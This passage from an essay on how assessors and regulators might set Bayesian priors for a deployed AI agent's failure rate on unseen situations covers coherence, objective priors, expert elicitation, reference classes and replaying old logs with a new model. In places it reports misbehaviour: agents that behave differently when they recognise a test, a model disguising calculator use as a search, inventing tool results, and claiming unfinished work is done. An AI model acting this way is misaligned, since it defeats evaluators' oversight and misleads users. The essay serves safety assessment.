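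## Objective and subjective accounts of a justified prior

The developer and the regulator could settle their dispute with ten sessions without clues only because both assumed that behaviour in those sessions is a guide to behaviour with customers. Any estimate of q_u, the failure probability on unseen kinds of situation, needs an assumption like this, and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply it. On the subjective account of probability, the assumption is a personal judgement, and assessors only have to keep their judgements consistent with one another. On the objective account, evidence and general rules narrow the choice to one prior, or nearly one.

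### Hume's problem

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past. We can't get one from logic, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature will change its course. We can't get one from experience either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes the conclusion.

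A developer might point out that its last ten products all had clean tests and then clean deployments. This record supports a prediction about the eleventh product only if that product resembles the others in whatever made their tests informative, and the ten cases can't establish that resemblance by themselves.

Bayesian reasoning has the same limit. The prior that gives every pattern of passes and failures the same probability breaks no rule of probability, yet an assessor who holds it learns nothing from 200,000 passes. Other assessors learn from the passes because their priors already link past sessions to future ones. The philosopher Colin Howson concluded in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that Bayesian reasoning, like deductive logic, takes us from assumptions to conclusions but doesn't justify the assumptions. If he is right, nobody can justify a prior without making assumptions, and the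 two accounts differ over what weaker standard to apply.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that we measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. In the version Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s, a credence of 0.3 in an event means that the person would either buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

Suppose an assessor gives a credence of 0.3 to a serious failure in the office agent's first month and 0.6 to a month without one. A bookmaker buys a ticket on each outcome from the assessor, for $30 and $60, and each ticket pays $100 if its outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the assessor takes in $90, pays out $100 and loses $10 whatever the agent does. If the credences added up to 1.1, the bookmaker would sell both tickets to the assessor for $110 and again make $10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called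 a Dutch book, and credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. De Finetti showed that credences are coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability.

These bets all take place at one time, and the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that they don't settle how to change credences when evidence arrives. David Lewis extended the argument to people who plan in advance how they will update. Suppose an assessor gives 0.8 to a clean pilot and, on the condition that the pilot is clean, 0.5 to a clean year. The assessor also plans to raise the second figure to 0.7 after a clean pilot. The bookmaker then makes three trades, each at a price that the assessor considers fair at the time:

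1. Before the pilot, the bookmaker buys from the assessor, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the year is clean. They cancel the deal if the pilot isn't clean.
2. Before the pilot, the bookmaker sells the assessor, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if the pilot is clean.
3. After a clean pilot, the bookmaker sells the assessor, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the year is clean.

If the pilot is clean, the payouts on the two $100 tickets cancel out, but the assessor still loses $20 on them and wins only $2 on the pilot. If the pilot isn't clean, the assessor loses $8. The assessor could have avoided this certain loss by planning to stay at 0.5, as Bayes' theorem requires.

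One objection to betting arguments is that people can refuse to bet. The statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting from preferences between actions. He proved that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms choose as if they were maximising expected value, using one probability distribution and one scale of values.

Coherence is useful in a safety case because a reviewer can check for it without knowing anything about the agent. For example, an assessor might give a 5% chance that at least one of 1,000 unseen sessions will fail, but also expect 10% of those sessions to fail. These judgements conflict, because even if all 1,000 sessions failed whenever any did, the expected share of failures would be only 5%.

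Coherence places no limit on q_u. An assessor who is certain that q_u is 0.001 and one who is certain that it is 0.5 are both coherent, though the second expects 500 times as many serious failures in unseen sessions. Subjectivists accept this. De Finetti thought that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief, so no prior is the correct one. His answer to Hume's problem of induction used exchangeability, the judgement that the order of a series of cases doesn't affect its probability. People who make that judgement will usually learn from past cases, but coherence doesn't require them to make it.

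### Logical probability

Keynes held that logic determines how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, although he doubted that this strength can always be expressed as a number. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these logical relations between evidence and conclusions, and that other people seemed to agree very little about them.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate the degrees of support from the structure of a formal language. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he arrived at a whole family of rules. When there are two possible outcomes and s of n sessions have failed, the chance that the next one fails is

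(s + λ/2) / (n + λ).

The number λ sets how slowly the assessor learns. Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule, and after 200,000 clean sessions the chance of a failure in the next session is 5 in a million. With λ = 2,000 it is about 5,000 in a million. As λ grows without limit, the chance approaches 1/2 and the assessor learns nothing. Carnap found no purely logical reason to prefer one value of λ, so his programme, which was meant to replace personal judgement, still requires someone to choose it.

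Some objectivists still treat the choice of prior as a matter of logic. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) argues that probability measures evidence, so propositions must be equally probable when no evidence favours one over another. It calls this "pure reason". Norton would object that a probability may not be able to represent an absence of evidence at all.

### Williamson's three norms

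The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a version of the objective account that gives evidence a larger role. Williamson, in *Objective Bayesianism*, builds it on three norms:

- **Probability.** Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.
- **Calibration.** If evidence establishes that the physical chances lie in a certain set, degrees of belief should lie in that set too, or in a mixture of its members.
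- **Equivocation.** Degrees of belief should otherwise stay non-committal, and come close to 0 or 1 only where the first two norms force them to.

Suppose records from comparable agents establish that the chance of a serious failure in an unseen session is between 1% and 20%. The calibration norm requires a credence in that range. The equivocation norm selects the value closest to 50%, which is 20%, so the assessor expects 8,000 failures in the year's 40,000 unseen sessions. Without the records, the credence would be 50% and the expected number 20,000. The norms therefore select the most pessimistic value in the range when evidence shows that failures are fairly rare.

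The evidence also makes the probability of failure depend less on how the assessor describes the outcomes. Without evidence, equivocation gives failure a probability of 1/2 if the list treats failure as a single outcome, and 3/4 if it separates the three types of failure. With the records, the probability is 20% on either list.

Williamson does not think that evidence always fixes a single rational credence. According to *Invariant Equivocation*, objective Bayesianism is still a minority view, and its few advocates also disagree about what it means to be maximally equivocal.

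The calibration norm also conflicts with ordinary updating, as Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, argues with a coloured die. We know that this die lands red with a frequency of 2/3. We know nothing about its numbers, so we give a 5 or 6 a probability of 1/3. We then learn that the next throw will be red exactly if it is a 5 or 6. Let x be the prior probability that it is both red and a 5 or 6. The probability that it is neither is

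1 − 2/3 − 1/3 + x = x.

The two remaining cases are equally probable, so Bayes' theorem gives red a probability of 1/2. This gives the measured frequency no more weight than the guess. Williamson thinks the probability should stay at 2/3, so instead of updating in the ordinary way, he applies the three norms afresh to all the evidence.

A defender of Bayes' theorem can reasonably reply that in the example we learn which faces are red, which is more information than a match between two statements about one throw. A prior that covers the possible colourings can give 2/3 once we learn the colouring. Still, the example is a warning to anyone who combines a well-supported failure rate with a placeholder, because a single probability doesn't show which of the two rests on evidence.

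### Indifference as protection against the worst case

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a person without evidence should stay non-committal because doing so limits how inaccurate they can be. His *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (2022) summarises the argument and describes several measures of inaccuracy, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth.

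If an assessor assigns credence p to failure and 1 − p to a pass, the Brier score is 2(1 − p)² when the session fails and 2p² when it passes. At p = 0.1, the score is 1.62 for a failure and 0.02 for a pass. At p = 0.5, it is 0.5 in both cases, and any other value of p has a higher worst-case score.

The general argument requires two assumptions about the measure of inaccuracy. Equal credences must be equally inaccurate whichever possibility is true, and a person who holds them must expect them to be more accurate than any alternative. Let a be this constant inaccuracy. By the second assumption, any other set of credences has an average inaccuracy above a when all the possibilities are weighted equally. Its inaccuracy must therefore exceed a in at least one possibility, so its worst-case inaccuracy is higher than that of equal credences. Pettigrew adds the principle that credences are irrational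 if an alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy, and only equal credences satisfy this principle.

The mathematics is simple and sound, so the dispute is about that principle. An assessor at p = 0.1 accepts a worse result if the session fails in exchange for a much better one if it passes, which isn't obviously irrational. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that Pettigrew's version of indifference makes learning from experience impossible, because an assessor who gives every pattern of passes and failures the same probability can't learn from earlier results. Williamson's version partly escapes this objection because, under the calibration norm, new evidence about chances changes the credence.

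Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, supports equivocation with a similar argument about practical losses. He assumes that full belief in a truth incurs no loss, that the loss grows as belief in the truth falls, that the loss on a proposition depends only on the belief in that proposition, and that losses on independent matters add up. Under these assumptions, the loss must be proportional to −log of the credence. The beliefs with the lowest worst-case expected loss then satisfy all three of his norms.

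But Williamson denies that indifference brings a person closer to the truth. He argues that if there is no evidence, even a credence of zero in some possibility is compatible with the evidence, so requiring equal credences goes beyond what the evidence supports. He thinks practical aims can justify going beyond the evidence. In his example, a cancer patient's evidence puts her chance of survival between 56% and 86%, and confidence improves survival. She has a practical reason to believe the higher figure, though the evidence favours it no more than the lower one.

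On this reading, a developer who gives q_u an equivocal value is being cautious, and the regulator may ask whether that caution suits the decision. Williamson's loss function penalises false alarms and missed failures equally, but a missed leak of confidential files may do far more harm than a delayed release. Williamson allows a different loss function when people know what is at stake.

*Safe Probability* (2016) raises a related doubt about treating objective priors as beliefs. It suggests that most objective Bayesians would not bet on some implications of their own priors. Jeffreys' prior, for instance, gives a 2% chance that the office agent fails in more than 99.9% of unseen sessions. A subjectivist who believed this would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the agent does fail that often, but few users of the prior would.

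### Berger and Goldstein on scientific and regulatory use

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a pair of papers on the two accounts, with comments from other statisticians. *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (Berger, 2006) recommends formal objective methods and warns against casual ones. *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (Goldstein, 2006) argues that the subjective approach is the only feasible method for many important practical problems and has an essential role in science. Its topics include testing systems that must be highly reliable.

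Berger based much of his case on the needs of institutions. Scientists often come to statisticians for an objective check on their work, and regulators value the appearance of objectivity. In a drug trial, most of the scientists who know the drug are employed by the company that wants to sell it, so agencies prefer not to use their opinions as priors. The same problem affects the office agent, because the people who know most about it work for its developer. Berger admitted that this argument is somewhat superficial, and that subjective methods may be essential for regulating medical devices.

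Berger's stronger argument was that objective priors can perform well in repeated use. A psychiatrist had asked him for an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test result is ill. Berger suggested Jeffreys' priors for the three unknown rates. In simulations with 20 observations for each rate, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true probability between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. Intervals from one standard classical method missed it between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time and were longer on average.

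That success depended on having some data for each rate. There is no data for an unseen kind of session, so the 95% interval for q_u under Jeffreys' prior runs from about 0.15% to 99.85%, which gives a regulator almost no basis for a decision.

Berger also described how hard it is to get priors from experts. He worked on an analysis of vehicle fuel efficiency with about 3,000 unknowns, some of which had effectively no data. His team trained statistically sophisticated engineers, at great expense, to state their uncertainty, yet different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped. The team mostly used objective priors for the unknowns that had data, including the most politically contentious ones. So even Berger used subjective priors where he had effectively no data, and anyone estimating q_u is in the same position.

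Berger and Goldstein disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) said he disagreed with little in Goldstein's paper and was taking a more extreme position than he perhaps believed. In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) called Berger's paper an excellent overview of the case for the objective position and noted its emphasis on practical advantages. In *Kinds of Bayesians*, Kass (2006) thought the two would very likely reach similar conclusions from a particular set of data. That is reassuring for ordinary statistics, but there are no data on unseen kinds of situation from which they could reach similar conclusions.

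Other commentators questioned the word "objective". Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, argued that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs both coherence and calibration. He added that whether diffuse priors help depends on how the statistician judges known and unknown quantities to be related. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, considered Bayesian methods objective if they perform well in repeated use. Applying that standard to AI systems requires deciding which uses to count. Gelman (2011), in *Bayesian Statistical Pragmatism*, made the general point that checking calibration is objective, although choosing the events to check takes judgement.

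### Whether evidence brings people together

If any coherent prior is allowed, a developer could seemingly pick whichever one makes the product look safe. Subjectivists usually reply that the choice matters less as evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem to this effect in 1962.

Two people with priors P and Q watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' theorem. The main condition is that Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero probability. In other words, P doesn't rule out anything that Q considers possible. Let A be any event about the rest of the sequence after the first n observations. Then

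the largest difference between P(A | first n observations) and Q(A | first n observations), over all such A, tends to zero as n grows,

with probability 1 according to Q. The second person can therefore be certain that the first will come to agree with them about every prediction. If neither person rules out anything the other considers possible, both can be certain of this.

This agreement covers only the sequence that both people observe. Suppose one assessor thinks the office agent is careful everywhere and another thinks it is careful only on the kinds of task in the test set. If the sequence consists of test sessions, they will come to agree about all further test sessions. Failures on unseen kinds of task aren't events in that sequence, so the theorem doesn't imply that the assessors will agree about them.

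If the two assessors watch customer sessions instead, about one session in 500 will be of an unseen kind, so ten should arrive within the first 5,000, or a little over two hours of traffic. If q_u is 0.5, about five of the ten will fail seriously. The assessors will then soon agree, provided someone notices the failures, but their evidence will be the harm they were supposed to predict.

The condition about excluded possibilities also matters. Suppose one assessor is certain that the agent's failure probability is exactly zero, and another spreads a uniform prior over all failure probabilities. After many clean sessions, the two nearly agree about the next one. But the uniform prior gives zero probability to the agent never failing, so however long the clean run, the second assessor remains certain that the agent will eventually fail, while the first remains certain that it never will. The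 difference in the theorem therefore stays at 1, its largest possible value. If the second assessor had given a prior probability of 10% to the failure probability being exactly zero, the condition would have held and a long clean run would have brought their views together.

People can converge on a mistake. Two assessors who both give zero probability to the possibility that an agent recognises tests can agree completely about its future behaviour and be wrong for the same reason. Williamson (2022) notes that philosophers tend to find convergence results unsatisfying because they hold only in the long run and under certain conditions. The long-run limitation is especially serious for a regulator who must decide this month. The theorem doesn't answer Hume either, because its condition is an assumption about the two priors.

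### Eliciting priors from experts

A subjective prior often comes from several experts, and analysts have developed formal procedures for questioning them. An expert who gives a single number for q_u says very little about how uncertain they are, so analysts usually ask for quantiles, such as a value that the expert is 95% sure q_u does not exceed.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. The analyst chooses quantities from the experts' field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each, the experts state a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. If an expert's uncertainty is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest quantile. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the observed ones. For N questions, the analyst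 calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and finds how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The analyst multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the result as the expert's weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values fall in the four ranges, so the formula gives 1.5 and a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the formula gives 15 and a score of about 0.002. The first expert gets more than 300 times the weight of the second, unless the second's ranges are much narrower.

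Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 professional studies by hiding some of the test questions, calculating the weights from the rest, and scoring the combined forecasts on the hidden ones. When they used 80% of the questions to calculate the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. Much of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting was better calibrated on the hidden questions.

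The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, relies instead on group discussion led by a trained facilitator. The experts review the same file of evidence and write down their judgements privately. The facilitator then shows them one another's distributions, and they discuss the differences. Finally, they agree on what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF produces a documented argument that a regulator can examine, but it doesn't require test questions, so its results are harder to score. In *Science, subjectivity and software*, his contribution to the 2006 debate, O'Hagan considered weakly informative priors essential in practice but warned against overstating their role.

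Both procedures leave the prior partly unspecified. An expert on the office agent might say that q_u is as likely to be above 1% as below it, and has a 5% chance of being above 10%. Those two statements are consistent with an expected q_u anywhere from 0.95% to 10%, or 380 to 4,000 expected failures in the year's unseen sessions, depending on where the probability lies within each range. Berger shared Zhao and colleagues' worry about filling in the rest with a convenient curve, and recommended comparing the result with one from an objective prior.

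Experts have disagreed far more than this about AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), to find out whether discussion would narrow the gap. The gap barely narrowed, with the groups finishing at 0.12% and 20%. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could bring the groups closer together, but they expected the answer to even one of the most informative to close only about 5% of the gap.

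Lohn suggests that imprecise terms explain some of the disagreement, because a probability of 0.25 could express either substantial evidence or almost total ignorance. He proposes separate measures of belief and plausibility. Better terms might show where the groups differ, though wording alone seems unlikely to account for a factor of 250.

Past forecasts on nearer-term questions give some reason to doubt all these figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

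An analyst could use such results as test questions in Cooke's method. But the weights help only if experts who are good at forecasting benchmark results are also good at forecasting failures of a kind nobody has seen. Inferring this from the experts' answers to test questions raises the same problem the assessor had in inferring the agent's behavior in unseen situations from test sessions.

### Component priors in a monitoring framework

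A detailed mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk can still leave the choice of prior open, as *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) does. *CENTRY* proposes software that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system's datasets, hardware and models. The software starts with a prior for each component's hidden risk state and updates it after every interaction.

Banerjee and Raju list evidence that could inform each prior. For datasets, this includes the reliability of the sources and the presence of harmful content; for hardware, memory and computing speed; and for models, robustness and evidence of alignment. They compare rating a dataset to a film board rating a film before its release. But they give no rule for turning the evidence into a distribution and no values for the three component priors, so they have no specific choice to defend. They say that methods may vary between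 applications and that constructing informative priors for complex systems is an open research problem.

Where knowledge is weak, Banerjee and Raju suggest using a diffuse prior and checking how much it affects the results. The check is essential because a diffuse prior isn't neutral here. In their worked example, a component's risk rating is the probability that its hidden state is above zero, and the software intervenes on the model component if the rating exceeds 0.2. Suppose the prior for that component's state is a normal distribution centred on −0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is then 0.04, and the software does nothing. If we know less and raise the standard deviation to 2, the rating becomes 0.41, and the software intervenes before it has data from any interaction. A diffuse prior centred on zero gives a rating of 0.5.

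One of their theorems proves that the priors remain valid probability distributions as the software carries them forward in time. A Dutch book argument supports this kind of coherence, but it holds for badly chosen priors as well as good ones. Their example doesn't test the choice of prior either, because they assume the posterior values instead of calculating them from a prior and data. They have not yet tried the framework on real systems.

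### Convincing a regulator who has a different prior

A developer who accepts the subjective account has to treat the regulator's prior as a fact about the regulator, and look for evidence that would change the regulator's mind. Suppose the regulator will approve the office agent if the expected q_u is at most 0.005, or 200 serious failures in the year's unseen sessions. If only two hypotheses remain, q_u = 0.001 and q_u = 0.5, approval requires odds of about 124 to 1 in favour of the first.

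The developer starts at six to one in favour and the regulator at six to one against. Each clean session with no clues that it is a test roughly doubles the odds. The developer would be satisfied after five such sessions and the regulator after ten. A regulator whose odds started 250 times lower than the developer's would need 13. When evidence distinguishes well between the hypotheses, even a huge disagreement takes few observations to resolve.

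The regulator is much harder to convince if it doubts the evidence itself. Suppose that, after any number of clean sessions, the regulator still sees a 5% chance that the agent recognised them as tests and will fail in half of real unseen sessions. The expected q_u is then at least 0.025, or 1,000 failures in the year, and more sessions of the same design won't bring it below that. The developer has to find out what the regulator thinks the agent might be noticing and design a test without that cue. If the regulator is certain that the agent will recognise any test, no test result can help.

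On the objective account, the developer and the regulator should agree on the list of possible outcomes, the rule for setting the prior, and the standard for deciding what evidence establishes about the chances. If they do this before seeing the results, neither can later reject the estimate just because it is unwelcome. The regulator can still dispute the evidence, and may have good reason to, since the developer chose most of it.

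Under Williamson's norms the developer also carries the burden of proof, because the credence in failure stays at 50% until evidence lowers it. If records show that the chance of failure is between 1% and 20%, the expected number of failures is still 8,000. To reduce that number to 200, the developer would have to establish that the chance is at most 0.5%, either by testing the agent on new kinds of situation or by showing how comparable systems behaved when such situations were new to them.

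## Using past deployments as the prior

The developer of the office agent may already have the evidence about comparable systems that would lower the regulator's estimate. Suppose it has released five earlier office agents and kept their logs. For each agent, engineers find the sessions of kinds that pre-release testing missed and count the serious failures among them. The five failure rates are 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.002, 0.0035 and 0.02. An assessor who takes their average, 0.0055, as the expected value of q_u (the failure probability on unseen kinds of situation) expects 220 serious failures in the year's 40,000 unseen sessions.

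The uniform prior gave 20,000. Experience supports the new figure, provided the sixth agent is similar enough to the other five. De Finetti's concept of exchangeability makes that condition precise.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

If an assessor judges three sessions exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, a single failure is equally likely to come first, second or third. This assumption is weaker than independence, because an early failure may still raise the assessor's credence in later ones.

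De Finetti proved in the 1930s that this judgement about order has a surprisingly strong consequence. Suppose an assessor regards an endless series of passes and failures as exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution F, over numbers q between 0 and 1, such that any particular sequence of n results with k failures has the probability

∫ q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dF(q).

The same formula follows if every session fails independently with the same unknown probability q and F is our prior over q. An assessor who judges sessions exchangeable therefore has a prior over a failure probability, even if they have never thought about one. The theorem also let de Finetti, who rejected objective probabilities, interpret q as the long-run share of sessions that fail, which people could in principle observe.

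The theorem doesn't determine F. A uniform F gives Laplace's rule of succession, while an F with all its weight on q = 1/2 gives the prior under which an assessor learns nothing from 200,000 passes. Both priors are exchangeable, so people who agree about exchangeability can still disagree about how much to learn from a record.

The series also has to be endless, or at least much longer than the part we care about. Suppose we know that exactly one of two sessions will fail, and that both orders are equally probable. No F gives this result, because every F leaves some chance of two passes or two failures. With 20 million sessions, the difference between a finite and an endless series rarely matters.

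Sessions from different agents are not exchangeable if one agent is much more careful than another. De Finetti introduced a weaker condition for such cases, partial exchangeability, under which order does not matter within each group but the groups may differ. The developer can treat each agent's sessions as one group, and then separately judge that the six agents are exchangeable with one another. The unknown quantity is now the distribution of failure rates across agents, and each earlier agent provides one observation from it.

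Before anyone opens the logs, each of the six agents is equally likely to have the highest failure rate (ignoring ties), so the chance that the new one will be the worst is one in six. If the assessor keeps that figure after learning that the worst earlier rate was 0.02, there is a one in six chance of more than 800 serious failures. Reducing the chance to 5% would require 19 earlier agents. With longer logs from the same five, the assessor could measure their rates more precisely but would still have only five observations of how agents vary.

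Exchangeability also doesn't limit how far above 0.02 the new rate might be. To set a limit, the assessor needs a prior over how failure rates vary between agents. This prior is still invented, but the assessor has five observations to inform it, compared with none for a prior directly over the new agent's rate.

### The reference class problem

One agent accounts for almost three quarters of the total in the developer's average. Without it, the average falls to about 0.0019 and the expected number of failures to 75. The developer might argue that this agent used an outdated model and should not count. The regulator might reply that the new agent also uses a model the developer has never deployed.

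They are arguing about the reference class, the group of past cases whose record we use to estimate the chance of a new one. As Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains, we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability may change with the classification. The office agent belongs to many classes at once, and their records could easily look like this:

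| Class | Earlier agents | Average failure rate on unseen kinds | Expected failures in 40,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office agents from any developer | 40 | 0.01 | 400 |
| Office agents from this developer | 5 | 0.0055 | 220 |
| Agents built on the same underlying model | 3 | 0.03 | 1,200 |
| This developer's agents with a list of approved payees | 2 | 0.001 | 40 |

All four records could be accurate, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 30. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Under his rule, we would choose the developer's own agents over all office agents, but we couldn't choose between the developer's agents and agents built on the same model, because neither class contains the other. If we define the class by every feature we know about, its only member is the new agent, which has no record.

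Hájek argues that this problem affects the classical, logical, propensity and subjective interpretations of probability, as well as the frequency interpretation it is usually associated with. Some versions escape it, such as a subjectivism that requires only coherence, but he thinks they do so by leaving it unclear why probability should guide decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The agent can then have one failure probability given that it is an office agent and another given that it uses a certain model, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question unanswered, since the regulator still has to decide which probability to act on.

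The reference class problem is easier to handle across many predictions. Suppose two ways of classifying sessions lead to failure forecasts of 1% and 5% for the same 10,000 sessions. The first predicts about 100 failures and the second about 500, so counting the failures will show which is wrong. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A developer with millions of logged sessions can use such methods to predict sessions, but the release of one new agent is an individual case, so the methods can't solve the problem there.

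Knowing what causes the failures is usually the best basis for choosing a reference class. If engineers traced most earlier failures to the developer's own code for handling attachments, the developer's agents are the relevant comparison. If the failures came from the underlying model misreading instructions, other companies' agents built on that model are more informative, even if they do quite different work.

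### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid part of this problem by running the new system on situations from old logs. The old record then only has to show what users ask for, since the new system produces its own behaviour. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, is based on this idea. Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts used Jeffreys' rule to avoid rates of zero, describe the steps:

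1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar types of misbehaviour, then have an automated grader count each known type. The share of replies with a given type is the forecast for the candidate.
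5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content or responses, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work the model had not done. They excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with file attachments, so the traffic was very different from an office agent's.

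The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It later improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first asked whether the simulation could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The 13 cases come from three releases. Only four are from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. With smaller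 changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a type of misbehaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 times.

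Assuming that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model took much less work than the simulation and did about as well. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption, and the data did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

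The simulation came closer than last period's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is an advantage because large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a forecaster can't use the simulation for those and last period's rate for the rest. The result also suggests that the previous model in a series is a good reference class while successive models behave alike. That doesn't help a developer releasing its first agent, or one whose new model behaves differently from the last.

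The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer prediction, too low by a factor of about three.

An assessor could treat past forecast errors as exchangeable with the next one. A forecast of ten failures in 100,000 would then imply a 50% chance that the true rate is between about 6.7 and 15 in 100,000, and a small chance that it is 20 times the forecast. This prior is based on past results, but the 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from three releases by one company and a fault in the simulation can affect many categories at once.

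### Simulation errors and changes in traffic

A replay can go wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because users start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues measured these effects separately for GPT-5.4. To measure simulation error, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with what it had actually done. To measure the effect of changing requests, they compared its simulated replies to conversations from its own period with its simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period.

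Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old conversations were reasonably exchangeable with new ones, but simulated replies were sometimes a poor substitute for real ones. OpenAI considers this good news because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will do.

Traffic still changes over time. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's own adjustments during those weeks may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

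They also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator without access to a company's logs could therefore still make a rough forecast for a chatbot, though nobody has shown that this works for agents.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and accounts that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. They then used a model to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it chose the simulated session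 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the tool simulator had access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Guessing would give 50%. The developer of an office agent would need similar copies of mailboxes, calendars and payment systems.

### Failures that old conversations cannot reveal

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the same limit applied to the office agent's sessions, a type of failure slightly rarer than that could happen almost 100 times in the year without showing up in the simulation. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias, which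 is one of several ways to estimate rare failures.

New abilities are a more basic obstacle. If the earlier office agents could not make purchases, customers had no reason to ask them to pay an invoice, so even a larger sample of old conversations would not include one that leads up to such a request. Williams and colleagues warn that their proposed corrections would not be enough if old conversations don't bring out the risks of a new ability. They also caution against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden expansion in what models can do.

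For the office agent, replaying old logs would mainly reduce u, the share of sessions of an unseen kind. Real customers will have produced many situations that the test writers never thought of, and the developer can observe how the new agent handles them. Sessions that involve the payment tool would remain unseen, and for those the assessor has to rely on how earlier agents behaved when they gained a new tool, and on the judgement that this agent is exchangeable with them.

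### When a model recognises a test

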